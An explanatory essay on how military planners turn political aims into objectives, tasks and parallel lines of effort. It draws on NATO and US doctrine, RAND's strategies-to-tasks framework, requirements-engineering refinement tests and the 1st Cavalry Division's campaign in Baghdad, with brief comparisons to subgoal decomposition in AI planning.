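# Breaking Political Aims into Military Objectives and Lines of Effort, and the Comparison with Goal Hierarchies in AI

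## What are political aims, objectives and lines of effort?

Governments use armed force to obtain political results, such as a restored border or a rival's agreement to negotiate. The result a government wants is its political aim. No army unit can carry out an order to "make them negotiate", so a chain of headquarters turns the aim into military goals, called objectives, and keeps dividing them until each piece is a task that some unit can do. Planners often arrange the tasks in parallel strands, which American officers call lines of effort.

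Computer scientists have a related problem. Many AI planning programs split a goal into subgoals, and people who supervise an AI system on a long job often check its subtasks because they cannot easily judge the whole. In both fields, somebody has to trust that completing the parts will achieve what the person who set the goal wanted.

### Purpose and aim

The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz drew the basic distinction in *On War*, published from 1832. He wrote that nobody in his senses should start a war without knowing what he means to achieve by it and what he means to achieve in it. The first is the government's purpose (*Zweck* in German), and the second is the aim (*Ziel*) its forces pursue. A government whose purpose is a favourable treaty may give its army the aim of occupying a frontier province, so that its diplomats have something to trade. Even if the army takes the province,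 the government may not get its treaty, because the other side may not care enough about the province to bargain for it.

English usage has since shifted, which causes some confusion. Officials who speak of a "political aim" mean what Clausewitz called the purpose, the political result for which a government uses force. His *Ziel* is closer to what officers now call an objective. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, 2026) defines an objective as a clearly defined and attainable goal towards which a military operation is directed, such as seizing a piece of ground or neutralising an enemy force. "Doctrine" here means the official principles that guide a force's actions, which are authoritative but require judgement in applying them.

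### The levels of war

Clausewitz worked with two levels. Tactics was the use of forces in an engagement, and strategy was the use of engagements for the purpose of the war. Modern Western doctrine has three, and NATO defines each by the kind of decision that people make there:

- At the strategic level, a nation or alliance decides its security objectives and commits national resources, including military ones, to reach them.
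- At the operational level, commanders plan and run campaigns and major operations to accomplish the strategic objectives within a theatre, meaning a large region of operations.
- At the tactical level, formations and units plan and fight battles and engagements to accomplish the military objectives that higher commanders assign to them.

In NATO, a different body handles each level. The North Atlantic Council, where member governments are represented, gives political direction. Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE) plans at the military-strategic level. Joint force commands, which combine forces from more than one service, plan at the operational level. The component commands under them draw up the tactical plans.

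The United States was late to adopt the middle, or operational, level. Soviet officers had written about operational art since the 1920s, but Parkinson (2025), in *The Paradigm Shift in US Army Operational Thought 1982-2017*, dates the introduction of operational thought in the US Army to 1982, when the army added the operational level to its main field manual as part of a doctrine called AirLand Battle. In his foreword to the U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022), General James McConville, the army's chief of staff, traced AirLand Battle to the lessons American officers took from the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Parkinson concludes that operational art helped the army plan and carry out operations in support of US strategy after 2001, though other writers argue that the extra level separated political leaders from the conduct of their wars.

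The army's 2022 manual added a fourth level, theatre strategic, to the existing three. According to the U.S. Army's *Aligning the Sustainment Warfighter Function with FM 3-0*, the purpose was to highlight what the army's regional headquarters do during competition short of war.

### From end state to action

The current edition of NATO's AJP-5, Edition B, took effect on 17 June 2026. It describes a chain from the political aim of a conflict down to the actions of units. For example, suppose a militia has been firing missiles at merchant ships in a strait, and the NATO governments send a force so that trade through the strait will resume. The political aim is to resume trade.

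| Term | Meaning | Who sets it | In the strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | The conditions that would count as an acceptable conclusion | The directing political body, for NATO normally the North Atlantic Council | No ship comes under attack, and the coastal state polices its own shore |
| Military strategic objective | A goal that the armed forces must reach for the end state | The Council's planning directive, on the work of strategic-level planners | The militia gives up attacking ships |
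| Non-military strategic objective | A goal for diplomacy, information or economic measures | The same directive | The coastal government and the militia keep a ceasefire |
| Operational objective | What the joint force must achieve for the military strategic objectives | The operational commander and staff, subject to review by SHAPE | Militia commanders on the coast stop ordering launches |
| Decisive condition | A circumstance, effect or event that contributes materially to achieving an objective | The operational commander, on the staff's proposal | No new missiles reach the coast |
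| Effect | A change in the behaviour or physical state of a system | The commander's planning group | Smugglers refuse to carry missiles |
| Action | What units do to create the effect | The planning group identifies it; component commands plan it in detail | Warships stop and search suspect boats |

Planners work through the table from top to bottom, and the operation is then supposed to proceed in the reverse order. Actions create effects, effects bring about decisive conditions, and NATO holds that the force achieves its objectives by "aggregating decisive conditions". Officers also describe the chain as ends (the objectives), ways (the actions and effects) and means (the forces and other resources). A fourth term, risk, refers to the effects, good or bad, that uncertainty could have on the objectives.

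To find the decisive conditions, a staff looks for each side's centre of gravity, the main source of its strength, freedom of action or will to fight. It then asks what that source depends on and where it is weak. In the strait, the militia's centre of gravity might be its missile force, which depends on supplies that arrive by sea.

The military cannot achieve the whole end state alone, because diplomats or aid agencies have to deliver the non-military objectives and the armed forces can only contribute to them. NATO generally wants strategic and operational objectives phrased in terms of the effect on "key audiences", meaning the people whose behaviour has to change, although its own definition of an objective gives the capture of a terrain feature as an example. A staff can see whether its troops hold a hill, but will find it much harder to establish whether militia commanders have given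 up attacking ships or are only waiting.

Staffs track progress with two kinds of measures. A measure of performance shows whether a unit did its task, for instance how many boats the warships searched. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the situation changed as the plan required, for instance whether missiles still arrive.

American documents use some of these terms at a different level from NATO's, so a reader moving between the two has to check which level is meant each time. NATO's end state is a political statement, whereas the US armed forces' *Joint Planning* has commanders work towards a "military end state", which can be reached long before the political conclusion. *Joint Planning* also treats the objective as the most important element in the design of an operation, because it is the reason for the mission.

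### Lines of operation and lines of effort

A plan of any size has many decisive conditions, which NATO arranges along lines of operation. Each line is "a path linking decisive conditions to achieve an objective". In the strait, one line might link the end of missile deliveries to the loss of the launch sites, and then to the objective that local commanders stop ordering launches. A second line might deal with the coastal state's police. The staff puts the conditions on each line in order so that it can measure progress and work out which forces each line will need and when. Resources seldom allow action on all lines at once, though that would often be ideal, so the commander usually has to name one line as the main effort and shift that priority as the operation goes on.

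American doctrine has two terms where NATO has one. A line of operations, in the American sense, is a geographical line that connects a force with its base and its objectives through a series of positions in space and time. An advance by road from a port to a capital is a simple example. A line of effort is a set of tasks and missions linked by a common purpose, wherever they take place. Training police, reopening courts and paying judges' salaries could all belong to a line of effort called "restore public order".

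On a geographical line, the terrain determines much of the order of the steps, because a column must reach the second bridge before it can cross it. On a line of effort, only the planners' theory of cause and effect links the tasks. If trained police officers join a faction, or go home because nobody pays them, the training has not advanced the line of effort, even though the task is complete.

AJP-5 lists twelve concepts for designing an operation, including the line of operation but not the line of effort. A NATO line of operation can still do everything an American line of effort does, because NATO's decisive conditions need not involve a battle or have any geographical relevance. It can also cut across functions and combine diplomatic or economic measures with military ones. American usage was once similar, and during the Iraq war the US counterinsurgency manual called these purpose-based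 lines "logical lines of operations".

Anyone who quotes the American definitions word for word should check the date of the edition. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2019), numbered ADP 3-0, is the army's authority for both terms, but that edition is probably no longer in force. An unofficial draft by the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), a group in the army's command for Europe and Africa, dates the present ADP 3-0 to 21 March 2025. The 2022 text of the companion manual, FM 3-0, is also out of date, since the army revised it in the same month, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*. The position of *Joint Planning*, numbered JP 5-0, is less clear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's public web page, *Joint Publications Planning Series*, describes it as the keystone document for joint planning but gives no edition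 date, and only holders of a military access card can open the full list. One edition in public circulation refers to contingency guidance for 2018–2020.

### Mission analysis, intent and mission command

The commander at each level must make sense of the goals from above before setting goals for the level below.

Mission analysis is the planning step in which a staff uses direction from above to work out what its force must achieve and within what limits. NATO expects the staff to establish where the mission fits "in the bigger picture", and to end the step with an initial design for the operation and guidance for subordinate headquarters. Mission analysis is the second of seven steps in American joint planning.

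The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result. NATO wants it to state, at a minimum, the conditions and objectives the commander means to achieve, whether the main activities happen together or in sequence, which risks the commander accepts, and how all this connects to the higher-level objectives. It is mainly useful when the plan no longer fits events and a subordinate has to choose without asking. Researchers have tested how much of it subordinates take in.

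Mission command is the style of leadership that relies on this statement. NATO sums it up as "centralised intent and decentralised execution". The senior commander explains what the force must achieve and why, and lets the people on the spot decide most of how to do it. NATO expects such a force to take managed risks and adapt faster than its opponents.

Every line of the table could come true without the trade through the strait resuming. Suppose the warships search the boats, the smugglers quit, the missiles run out and the militia's commanders order no more launches. The ceasefire holds and local police patrol the shore. But insurers still price the strait as a war zone, and shipowners keep sending their vessels the long way round. No ship comes under attack, partly because so few ships are there.

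The planners did write a poor end state. But each headquarters below the Council took its goals from the one above and met them, and none of its own measures would have shown that anything was wrong. The case is invented and simplified, but it raises the question of whether every part can succeed while the overall purpose fails. The same question applies to real campaigns and to any machine that pursues a goal through subgoals.

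## How is a political aim broken down into objectives and tasks?

Before a staff can fill in a table like the one for the strait, somebody has to think of the objectives. Military writers have said little about how to do this. Vego (2026), in *Determining Operational Objectives*, complains that theorists and doctrine writers have paid little attention even to what counts as an operational objective. One of the more explicit procedures, called strategies-to-tasks, came from RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, at the end of the 1980s.

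Suppose that fighting between militias, and shelling from across the border, have driven 60,000 people out of a border province. Most of them live in camps near the capital. The government asks its allies for troops, and the political aim is that the displaced people return to the province and stay there. The planners settle on four objectives:

- The shelling stops.
- The militias inside the province disarm.
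- The police and courts work.
- The road from the capital opens.

As in the strait, the planners could achieve all four and still miss the aim, because the province might stay empty.

### Levels, and the strategies that connect them

*A Framework for Enhancing Operational Capabilities* (Kent and Simons, 1991) sets out six levels and illustrates them with the defence of Western Europe against the Soviet Union.

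| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental goals | The US Constitution | Citizens are physically safe and the nation is independent |
| National security objectives | The National Security Council and its staff | A Soviet campaign against Western Europe would fail |
| National military objectives | The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Conduct a robust forward defence |
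| Regional operational objectives | Planners for the region | Gain control of the air, partly by keeping enemy aircraft from flying |
| Military tasks | Planners for the region | Crater the enemy's runways |
| Functions | The authors of a detailed concept for each task | What each crew, aircraft and weapon does to crater a runway |

They define a strategy as a plan for using available resources to achieve specified objectives. Strategies connect the levels, because a plan for reaching the goals at one level "simultaneously defines objectives to be achieved at the next level". The government's plan for the province is to make it safe, restore the law there and connect it to the capital. Each part of that plan becomes an objective for someone at the next level, who then writes their own plan, and the parts of that plan become tasks.

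So the four objectives depend on both the aim and a choice about how to pursue it. A government that thought the families feared poverty more than shellfire would have written a different list. The choice also affects what each objective means. If the road only has to bring families home once, a single cleared lane in summer will do, but if farmers need it to sell their crops, it has to carry lorries all year. The order "open the road" fits both cases, so the engineers also need to know the strategy behind it.

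According to Kent and Simons, the Pentagon's budgets were already strategies of a kind, but they usually lacked an audit trail, meaning a record of how each use of resources served a recognised national objective.

### From buying weapons to running a campaign

RAND developed the framework to help officials decide what to buy. *A Framework for Defense Planning* (Kent, 1989) had presented it two years earlier as a way to link official strategy to the programmes that develop and procure military systems. Policymakers in Washington were receptive to the idea. In 1986 the Packard Commission, which President Reagan had set up to review defence management, found "no rational system" by which the executive and Congress could agree on a military strategy, the forces to carry it out and the money to pay for them. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of the same year required the president to send Congress an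 annual report on national security strategy.

Kent and Simons wanted officials to stop using the word "requirement" for hardware. They argued that the requirement is to achieve an objective or accomplish a task, and that a weapon is one means of doing so. An official who starts from "keep the enemy's aircraft on the ground" may think of mining the runway, an option that probably won't occur to one who starts from "we require a new bomber."

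A commander who uses the same hierarchy to run the campaign in the province needs its objectives, taken together, to be enough to win that war. Buyers prepare for many wars that may never happen, so a mine-clearing vehicle that would be useful in six of them may be a good purchase even though it would not win any. The commander also has to decide when each task happens and how much effort it gets. Kent and Simons include these decisions in what they call a concept of employment, and they point out that forces working on one task are unavailable for the others.

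*An Objectives-Based Approach to Military Campaign Analysis* (Pirnie and Gardiner, 1996) applied the hierarchy to whole campaigns. It added a level for the missions of combatant commanders, the officers in charge of American forces in a region, and used the Persian Gulf War as its model. That war was a favourable case because the coalition's main political aim was to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, which an army can do directly. An army can't directly achieve the aim in the province, which depends on what 60,000 people decide.

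*A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren, 2007) applies the idea to daily operations. It proposes linking every target for intelligence collection to the tasks, objectives and commander's guidance above it, with a relative value attached. When a new target turns up, an officer can quickly compare the value of observing it with that of the observations already scheduled. Suppose a drone is watching the road when somebody reports a gun moving up to the border. The staff has weighted the shelling objective 0.4 and the road 0.2, and expects the drone to be equally useful in either place, so it sends the drone to the gun.

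Fixed weights can mislead, though, when an aim needs all of its objectives. Suppose the staff puts the chance of success at 0.9 for three of the objectives and 0.5 for the road. If the drone adds 0.1 to the road's chances, the chance that all four succeed rises by about 0.07. If it instead adds 0.1 to the chance that the shelling stops, the joint chance rises by about 0.04. On those figures, the drone should stay where it is, despite the weights.

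### Tasks for one objective

Take the road. It is 90 kilometres long, crosses two rivers and has been closed since the fighting began. The planners derive five tasks:

- Engineers clear the mines from the road and its verges.
- Engineers replace the two demolished bridges.
- Infantry remove the checkpoints where militiamen charge tolls.
- Patrols protect drivers by day and night.
- The transport ministry repairs the surface after each winter.

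Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do, has a rule for when to stop dividing a goal. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde describes a method called KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), in which analysts divide a goal until each piece can be assigned to a single agent, which may be a person, a device or a program. The piece is called a requirement if the agent is part of the software being designed, and an expectation if the agent is part of the surroundings, where the software cannot enforce it.

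The same distinction applies to the road tasks. The commander can give orders to the engineers, the infantry and the patrols. The ministry's repairs are an expectation, as is any assumption in the plan that bus companies will start running again.

The work also does not have to go strictly from the top down. In an earlier survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde recommends asking "how" about a goal to find its subgoals and "why" about a subgoal to find the goal it serves. An officer asked why patrols guard the road might answer that drivers must feel safe enough to use it. That goal also requires someone to tell the drivers about the patrols.

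A list of tasks can also leave unclear whether the force needs all of them. Kent and Simons divide "suppress generation of enemy air sorties" into six tasks, including cratering runways, damaging aircraft in their shelters and pinning down takeoffs. A commander would hardly need complete success in all six, since an aircraft destroyed in its shelter can't take off even if the runway is intact. The road example, however, requires all five of its tasks. A diagram that only has lines from parents to children doesn't distinguish the two cases.

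KAOS distinguishes AND-refinements, in which all the subgoals together are sufficient for the parent goal, from OR-refinements, which list alternatives that are each sufficient on their own. Van Lamsweerde traces this notation to early artificial intelligence research on reducing problems to smaller ones. The engineers have an OR choice at each river, where they could rebuild the bridge or run a ferry.

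### Three tests for a breakdown

In *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) worked on reusable patterns for dividing goals, which analysts can prove correct once and then apply many times. The patterns rely on an exact definition of a correct refinement, which van Lamsweerde gives as three conditions. In these conditions, G is the goal, G₁ to Gₙ are its subgoals, and ⊨ means "entails". Dom is what the planners take to be true of the world, which for a military plan has to include the stated assumptions.

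1. Completeness: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G. There is no possible situation in which all the subgoals and assumptions hold and the goal fails.
2. Consistency: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false. The subgoals and assumptions can all hold together.
3. Minimality: if any one subgoal is removed, the others together with Dom no longer entail G. No subgoal is superfluous.

It is best to check consistency first. Suppose the neighbouring state agrees to stop the shelling if no armed government personnel come within 20 kilometres of the border. The province is only 15 kilometres deep, so every town in it lies inside that zone, yet the police objective calls for armed officers in every town. Each objective looks reasonable to the people working on it, but they cannot both succeed. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so this plan would pass the completeness test.

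Now suppose the diplomats get the limit reduced to two kilometres, which leaves every town open to the police. All four objectives are met. But the first families to drive home find their houses occupied by people who fled fighting elsewhere and have nowhere to go, so the families return to the camps. The list of objectives was incomplete because it didn't include getting families their houses back.

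A second gap is harder to spot, and van Lamsweerde gives a railway example of the same kind. The designers wanted each train to move on to the next block of track. Their two subgoals were that the signal eventually turns to "go" and that a train on its block when the signal shows "go" moves on. When the analysts compared these with a standard pattern, they found that a third subgoal was missing, which was that the train waits on its block until it moves on. Without it, the train could roll back to the previous block before the signal changed.

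Displaced families are in the train's position. Let C mean that a family is displaced and still intends to return, D that the province is ready, and T that the family goes home. The sign ◇ means "at some later time", and C W T means that C goes on holding unless T happens. The railway pattern then has three parts:

- C ⇒ ◇D. While the family waits, the province will at some point be ready.
- C ∧ D ⇒ ◇T. A family still waiting when the province is ready will go home.
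- C ⇒ C W T. The family goes on waiting unless it goes home.

The proof is short. By the third statement, the family either goes home at some point or waits for ever. If it waits for ever, it is still waiting when the province becomes ready, and by the second statement it goes home. Without the third statement the proof collapses. The province may be ready in the fifth year, when the parents have jobs in the capital and the children have grown up there. The planners' four objectives describe only the province, so the staff could complete all of them too late to matter. (Staying there, once home, would need subgoals of its own.)

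Van Lamsweerde also describes a program that searches for such gaps by looking for a sequence of events in which every subgoal and every known fact holds but the goal still fails. In the railway case, it found the sequence in which the train rolls backwards. A staff can do something similar by imagining that, three years from now, all four objectives have succeeded but the camps are still full, and asking what happened. The program searches only sequences up to a fixed length, so it can reveal gaps but cannot show that none remain, and a staff will be less thorough than the program.

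A planner can also easily cheat by writing down the assumption that displaced people will go home once the four objectives have succeeded. The list is then complete by definition, because completeness is always relative to what the planners have assumed. But since the assumption is written down, someone who has talked to people in the camps can object to it.

Suppose the planners complete the list by adding objectives for the houses and for keeping families willing to wait. An officer then proposes that the army also capture the ridge from which the guns fire. The list already includes an end to the shelling, which the neighbouring state has agreed to, and the aim follows without the ridge. Capturing the ridge is one way to stop the shelling, so it belongs a level lower, as an alternative to the agreement. If it stays on the list as a separate objective, soldiers may die for ground the plan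 doesn't need. We can use the minimality test to identify the ridge as superfluous only because the list is complete. If a full list doesn't entail the aim, no shorter version does either, so the test can't show that any objective is superfluous.

Vego advises commanders to list candidate objectives, keep those essential to the strategic objective, and check that they have adequate forces, space and time. Finally, they should consider what success would lead to, because the consequences may be a reason to drop the objective. Japan, for example, attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the US Pacific Fleet away from its invasion of the Philippines. The attack crippled the fleet's battleships for a time, but it also brought the American public solidly into the war.

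Vego has no separate step for checking whether the objectives left on the list are enough, but his account of Sicily in 1943 suggests that one would be useful. The Allies overran the island in about 38 days, but they had landed as far as they could from Messina, the port nearest the mainland. Some 60,000 Germans and 70,000 Italians escaped through it with most of their heavy equipment. Vego blames the escape on the Allies' focus on taking terrain and cities instead of defeating the German forces.

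No list of objectives can strictly entail a political aim that depends on what 60,000 people decide, because people are hard to predict. Van Lamsweerde applies the three conditions only to goals that are clearly either satisfied or not. The earlier survey by van Lamsweerde explains that, for softer goals, requirements engineers settle for subgoals that should achieve the parent "within acceptable limits". For the province, planners can express those limits as a probability that meeting the objectives will achieve the aim.

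### The arithmetic of joint objectives

Go back to the original four objectives, and give each a 0.9 chance of success. Assume that the aim needs all four and that they are independent, so that success in one makes success in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

A staff that is 90% confident of achieving each objective should expect to miss at least one about a third of the time.

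This leaves out the strangers in the houses and the families who have stopped waiting. Suppose that when all four objectives succeed, the families return and stay only 70% of the time, and that they never do so otherwise. The chance of reaching the aim is then

0.66 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46.

The plan is slightly more likely to fail than to work, although each objective looks likely to succeed on its own. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the 70% in advance for a single campaign. The calculation still helps in comparing ways to improve the plan.

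| Plan | All objectives succeed | Aim follows if they do | Aim reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objectives at 0.9 each | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Four objectives at 0.95 each | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Four better-chosen objectives at 0.9 each | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| A fifth objective, also at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the force halves its failure rate on every objective. In the third, the force performs no better, but the planners have chosen objectives that come closer to guaranteeing the aim, and the gain is slightly larger.

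The last row is probably the more realistic way to close a gap. The planners add an objective for the houses, which can also fail. If its chance of success is 0.9, adding it improves the plan only if it raises the chance that meeting the objectives achieves the aim from 70% to more than about 78% (0.7 ÷ 0.9). Even this calculation leaves out the troops and money the new objective takes from the other four.

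Independence is a strong assumption. The chance that all four objectives succeed would be 0.9 if they always failed together, perhaps because they all depended on one ceasefire, and 0.6 if no two ever failed together. With the 70% unchanged, the chance of reaching the aim is therefore between 0.42 and 0.63. The assumption that the aim is never reached when an objective fails is also too strict, because some families will go home under shellfire. If the aim were reached in a tenth of those cases, the overall figure would rise from 0.46 to 0.49.

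The same multiplication applies to the tasks under each objective. The road objective has five necessary tasks. Even if completing all five guarantees that the road opens, each task needs about a 0.98 chance of success for the objective to have a 0.9 chance. Alternatives raise the chance of success. If a bridge and a ferry each have a 0.7 chance of working, independently of each other, the chance that at least one works is 0.91.

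### What an audit trail proves

Kent and Simons work down a hierarchy from national objectives to tasks, with "a clear audit trail from top to bottom", and conclude that planners "can also integrate upward". By this they mean that forces perform the tasks, and the tasks together achieve the objectives. Their only argument for the upward step is that they have already worked downward.

An inspector can use an audit trail to check that every task has a parent objective, but not that the tasks together are enough to achieve the political aim. For example, the inspector can trace the new bridges to the open road, and the open road to the return of the families. If the mine clearance, the patrols and the whole police objective were cut, every remaining task would still have the same parent and the inspector would find nothing wrong, even though the plan would no longer have much chance of working.

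Van Lamsweerde's survey distinguishes completeness from pertinence. A set of requirements is complete if the goals can be proved from it and what is known about the world. A single requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. An audit trail is meant to show only pertinence, and it can fail to do so, because an officer can draw a line from the ridge to the end of the shelling without showing that anything depends on the ridge.

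An audit trail is still very useful to people who buy weapons, because it exposes programmes with no meaningful link to strategy, which critics in Congress had complained about. Kent and Simons also assign a group of officials, whom they call "Worriers", to compare the forces' capabilities with the operational objectives and identify critical deficiencies. The framework therefore includes a check on whether the forces are sufficient to achieve the operational objectives. Whether those objectives would achieve the national ones depends on the strategy above them, which the Worriers take as given.

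The trail also covers only part of the plan. National security objectives involve diplomatic, economic and military power, but Kent and Simons follow only the military objectives downward because they are writing about defence planning. For the province, a trail limited to military objectives would leave out the police and courts at the first step, with no visible gap in the steps that remain.

Vego would also keep the police and courts off the operational commander's list of objectives. He holds that accomplishing an operational objective requires lethal force, and that mixing in political matters makes it harder to see which objectives are important. He criticizes slides that US Central Command briefed to the White House in 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, which listed "Secure regional and international support" among the operational objectives. A shorter list may well be clearer. But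 the families will not stay in a province without police, so a plan that leaves the police off the commander's list has to make someone else responsible for them.

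## What do parallel lines of effort assume about one another?

A plan can give the police their own line of effort, alongside the fighting, so that somebody is responsible for them. American units in Iraq did this, and the practice spread from one division's plan into an army manual and then into national strategy. The people who run each line then choose their own actions, which may help or hurt the other lines.

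### From Baghdad to the counterinsurgency manual

Lines grouped by purpose are fairly new. They formally entered US doctrine in the 2001 edition of the army's main operations manual, according to Cody (2006) in *Leveraging Logical Lines of Operation in COIN* (counterinsurgency). That edition defined the lines but gave commanders hardly any guidance on how to draw them.

The 1st Cavalry Division worked out its own answer in Baghdad. It took over the city in April 2004, in the middle of an uprising, and led a task force that had 39,000 soldiers at its peak. Its commander, Major General Peter Chiarelli, described the plan a year later with another officer. Chiarelli and Michaelis (2005), in *Winning the Peace*, list five lines:

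- combat operations
- training and employing Iraqi soldiers and police
- essential services, such as water, sewerage and electricity
- governance
- economic pluralism, by which they mean a free market

Information operations, the division's effort to shape what people heard and believed, ran across all five.

The lines replaced a phased plan, in which an army first establishes security, then repairs the infrastructure and builds up the government, and leaves the economy until last. Chiarelli and Michaelis argue that this takes too long, because insurgents use the delay to win people over. For example, in April 2004 the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr's militia seized the electrical substations in Sadr City, a poor district in the north-east of Baghdad, and gained support by supplying uninterrupted power.

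They also thought that fighting and training alone would backfire. They divided the population into insurgents, supporters of the coalition and "fence-sitters", the majority, who were waiting to see who could offer them a future. If the division only killed insurgents and trained Iraqis to kill more of them, it gave the fence-sitters no reason to support it, and each death could produce new recruits for the insurgency.

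The U.S. Army's *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006), a counterinsurgency manual shared with the Marine Corps, suggested nearly the same lines, with information operations as a sixth. The army added that no list suits every case. It had written the lines for single campaigns, but a June 2008 article from CTC at West Point, a centre for the study of terrorism at the US Military Academy, proposed them as a framework for a global strategy.

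In *Campaign Planning*, a handbook for the army's staff college, Kem (2009) gives "lines of effort" as the army's term and "logical lines of operation" as the term shared by all the services. By the time of Kem's *Planning for Action* (2012), the shared doctrine had also adopted "line of effort". The U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014) has since replaced the 2006 manual.

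### The evidence from Sadr City

Chiarelli and Michaelis offer Sadr City as their main evidence that the lines worked. On 3 August 2004, during a ceasefire, more than 18,000 residents started paid work on the district's sewers, water pipes, power lines and rubbish. Two days later al-Sadr's militia attacked, and most of the work stopped. During the ten weeks of fighting that followed, the division arranged with contractors and local officials to restart the work within 72 hours of a new ceasefire, this time with over 22,000 jobs. Attacks on the coalition peaked at 160 a week during the fighting and averaged fewer than 10 a week after the ceasefire.

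The drop is large, but it is measured from the worst week of a battle to the average after the battle had ended. Attacks would have fallen steeply even if the jobs had done nothing. The militia was also worn out by then, and the average age of its fighters had fallen to between 13 and 15. Since the ceasefire, the jobs and the militia's exhaustion all came at the same time, nobody can separate their effects. Cody, who favours logical lines, accepts that the drop can't be credited with certainty to any single action. He points out that the division's measures of essential services were improving before August, and the violence broke out anyway.

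Chiarelli and Michaelis think al-Sadr attacked because the projects threatened his hold on the people he recruited from. They may be right. But if both a rise and a fall in attacks count as evidence that the projects were working, we can't use the number of attacks to judge whether they worked.

Their other evidence is that attacks came mostly from the parts of Baghdad with the worst services and the highest unemployment. This fits their theory, though those districts also differed from the rest of the city in other ways, and Sadr City was al-Sadr's base. Chiarelli was also judging his own campaign only months after it ended. Baghdad slid into a sectarian war in 2006, after his division went home.

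So the case for the five lines rests more on the argument against phases than on the figures. That argument is good, and it depends on the claim that electricity, jobs and fighting affect one another. If they do, how separately a headquarters runs the lines matters a great deal.

### When parts can be managed separately

In 1962 the American social scientist Herbert Simon described when people can treat the parts of a system one at a time. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the links between its parts are weak compared with the links inside them, but too strong to ignore entirely.

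He used a building as an example. Its outer walls let no heat through, the walls between its rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

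The two processes can run at very different speeds. Suppose there are two rooms of two cubicles each, and the temperature difference between the cubicles in a room halves every 20 minutes. If heat passes between the rooms at a hundredth of that rate, the temperature difference between the rooms takes about 33 hours to halve.

Simon's condition concerns a table of how readily heat passes between each pair of cubicles. If we group the cubicles by room, all the large numbers must fall into square blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks must be smaller than some low limit, ε. Each room's short-run behavior is then almost independent of the other rooms, and its long-run behavior depends on them only through their average temperatures.

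A commander whose lines of effort were like those rooms would have an easy job. Each line could run by itself for months, and the people running it would need only a single progress rating from each of the other lines.

Within one of Baghdad's lines of effort, the problems were closely linked. Chiarelli and Michaelis describe how uncollected rubbish clogged the sewers, sewage backed up and tainted the water supply, and the pumps that should have moved the sewage stood idle without electricity. It makes sense for one team to handle all of these problems.

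But the lines were also strongly linked. When the division needed a landfill in the south of the city, it had the contractor hire up to 4,000 labourers with hand tools instead of using machines. The landfill served the essential services line and the wages served the economic line, and the division hoped that both would draw recruits away from the insurgents. Progress on the economic line also made the new government look incompetent. As people in Baghdad gained purchasing power, they bought more petrol than the Iraqi-run distribution system could deliver, and by the end of the division's tour drivers were waiting for hours.

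The speed of a link matters as much as its strength. Simon's rooms affect one another over days, long after the cubicles inside each room have reached a common temperature. In Sadr City, if Chiarelli and Michaelis interpreted al-Sadr correctly, a project on the services line provoked a battle within two days. Line managers who met once a month would have learned about that link too late.

The U.S. Army's 2006 manual calls lines of effort "closely related" and compares them to the strands of a rope. It warns that neglecting one line can create a weakness on another that insurgents will exploit, and it gives Chiang Kai-shek's defeat in China in 1949 as an example. Chiang chose to defend the coastal cities, where his support had been strongest, but his own corrupt and undisciplined forces lost him that support. *The Secret of Future Defeat* similarly describes combat and stability operations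 as different in kind yet "tightly interconnected".

A headquarters introduces the assumption of weak links later, when it gives each line its own manager, staff and targets. People who work under that arrangement act as if Simon's condition held, whatever they believe about how the lines connect. Cody heard a series of commanders present their lines for Iraq at the army's staff college in 2004 and 2005. Each had drawn them differently, and he found it difficult to see how they connected with the lines of the units before and after, or with the strategic end state. *The Art of Campaigning* (Bell, Hollandsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that some planners in the major US commands still struggle to tie objectives and effects to the campaign plan. The planners say this is because staffs sometimes write plans in "stovepipes", separate offices that don't work together enough.

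### Raids and patrols

The army also says in the 2006 manual that success on one line reinforces success on the others. Even if this is always true, so that no line ever harms another, managing the lines separately can still go wrong.

A hypothetical brigade must decide how to use its infantry in one town. It can raid houses where it suspects insurgents are staying, or patrol the streets on foot every day. The aim needs at least 3 points each of security and local trust. The scores below are invented.

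| Use of the infantry | Security | Local trust | Aim reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids | 4 | 1 | No |
| Patrols | 3 | 3 | Yes |

If the brigade judges the officer in charge of the security line on security alone, he chooses raids, because 4 is more than 3. Trust then stops at 1 and the aim fails. The raids did no harm to trust. They even added a point, since some residents were glad to see the gunmen go. Patrols would have added three, but nothing in the officer's score told him so. (Computer scientists call a solution recursively optimal when each part is as good as possible by its own measure, and they have the same trouble with it.)

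This choice arose in Baghdad. The Iraqi interior ministry liked police "strike forces", which carried out quick, hard operations, while the division wanted policemen walking a beat. In a survey the division paid for, 72% of residents linked their sense of security to the presence of the police. The division recruited and vetted officers at close to the rate it thought the city needed, but the ministry sent many of the graduates to the strike forces or to desk jobs. Counting only trained policemen would have made this line of effort look successful.

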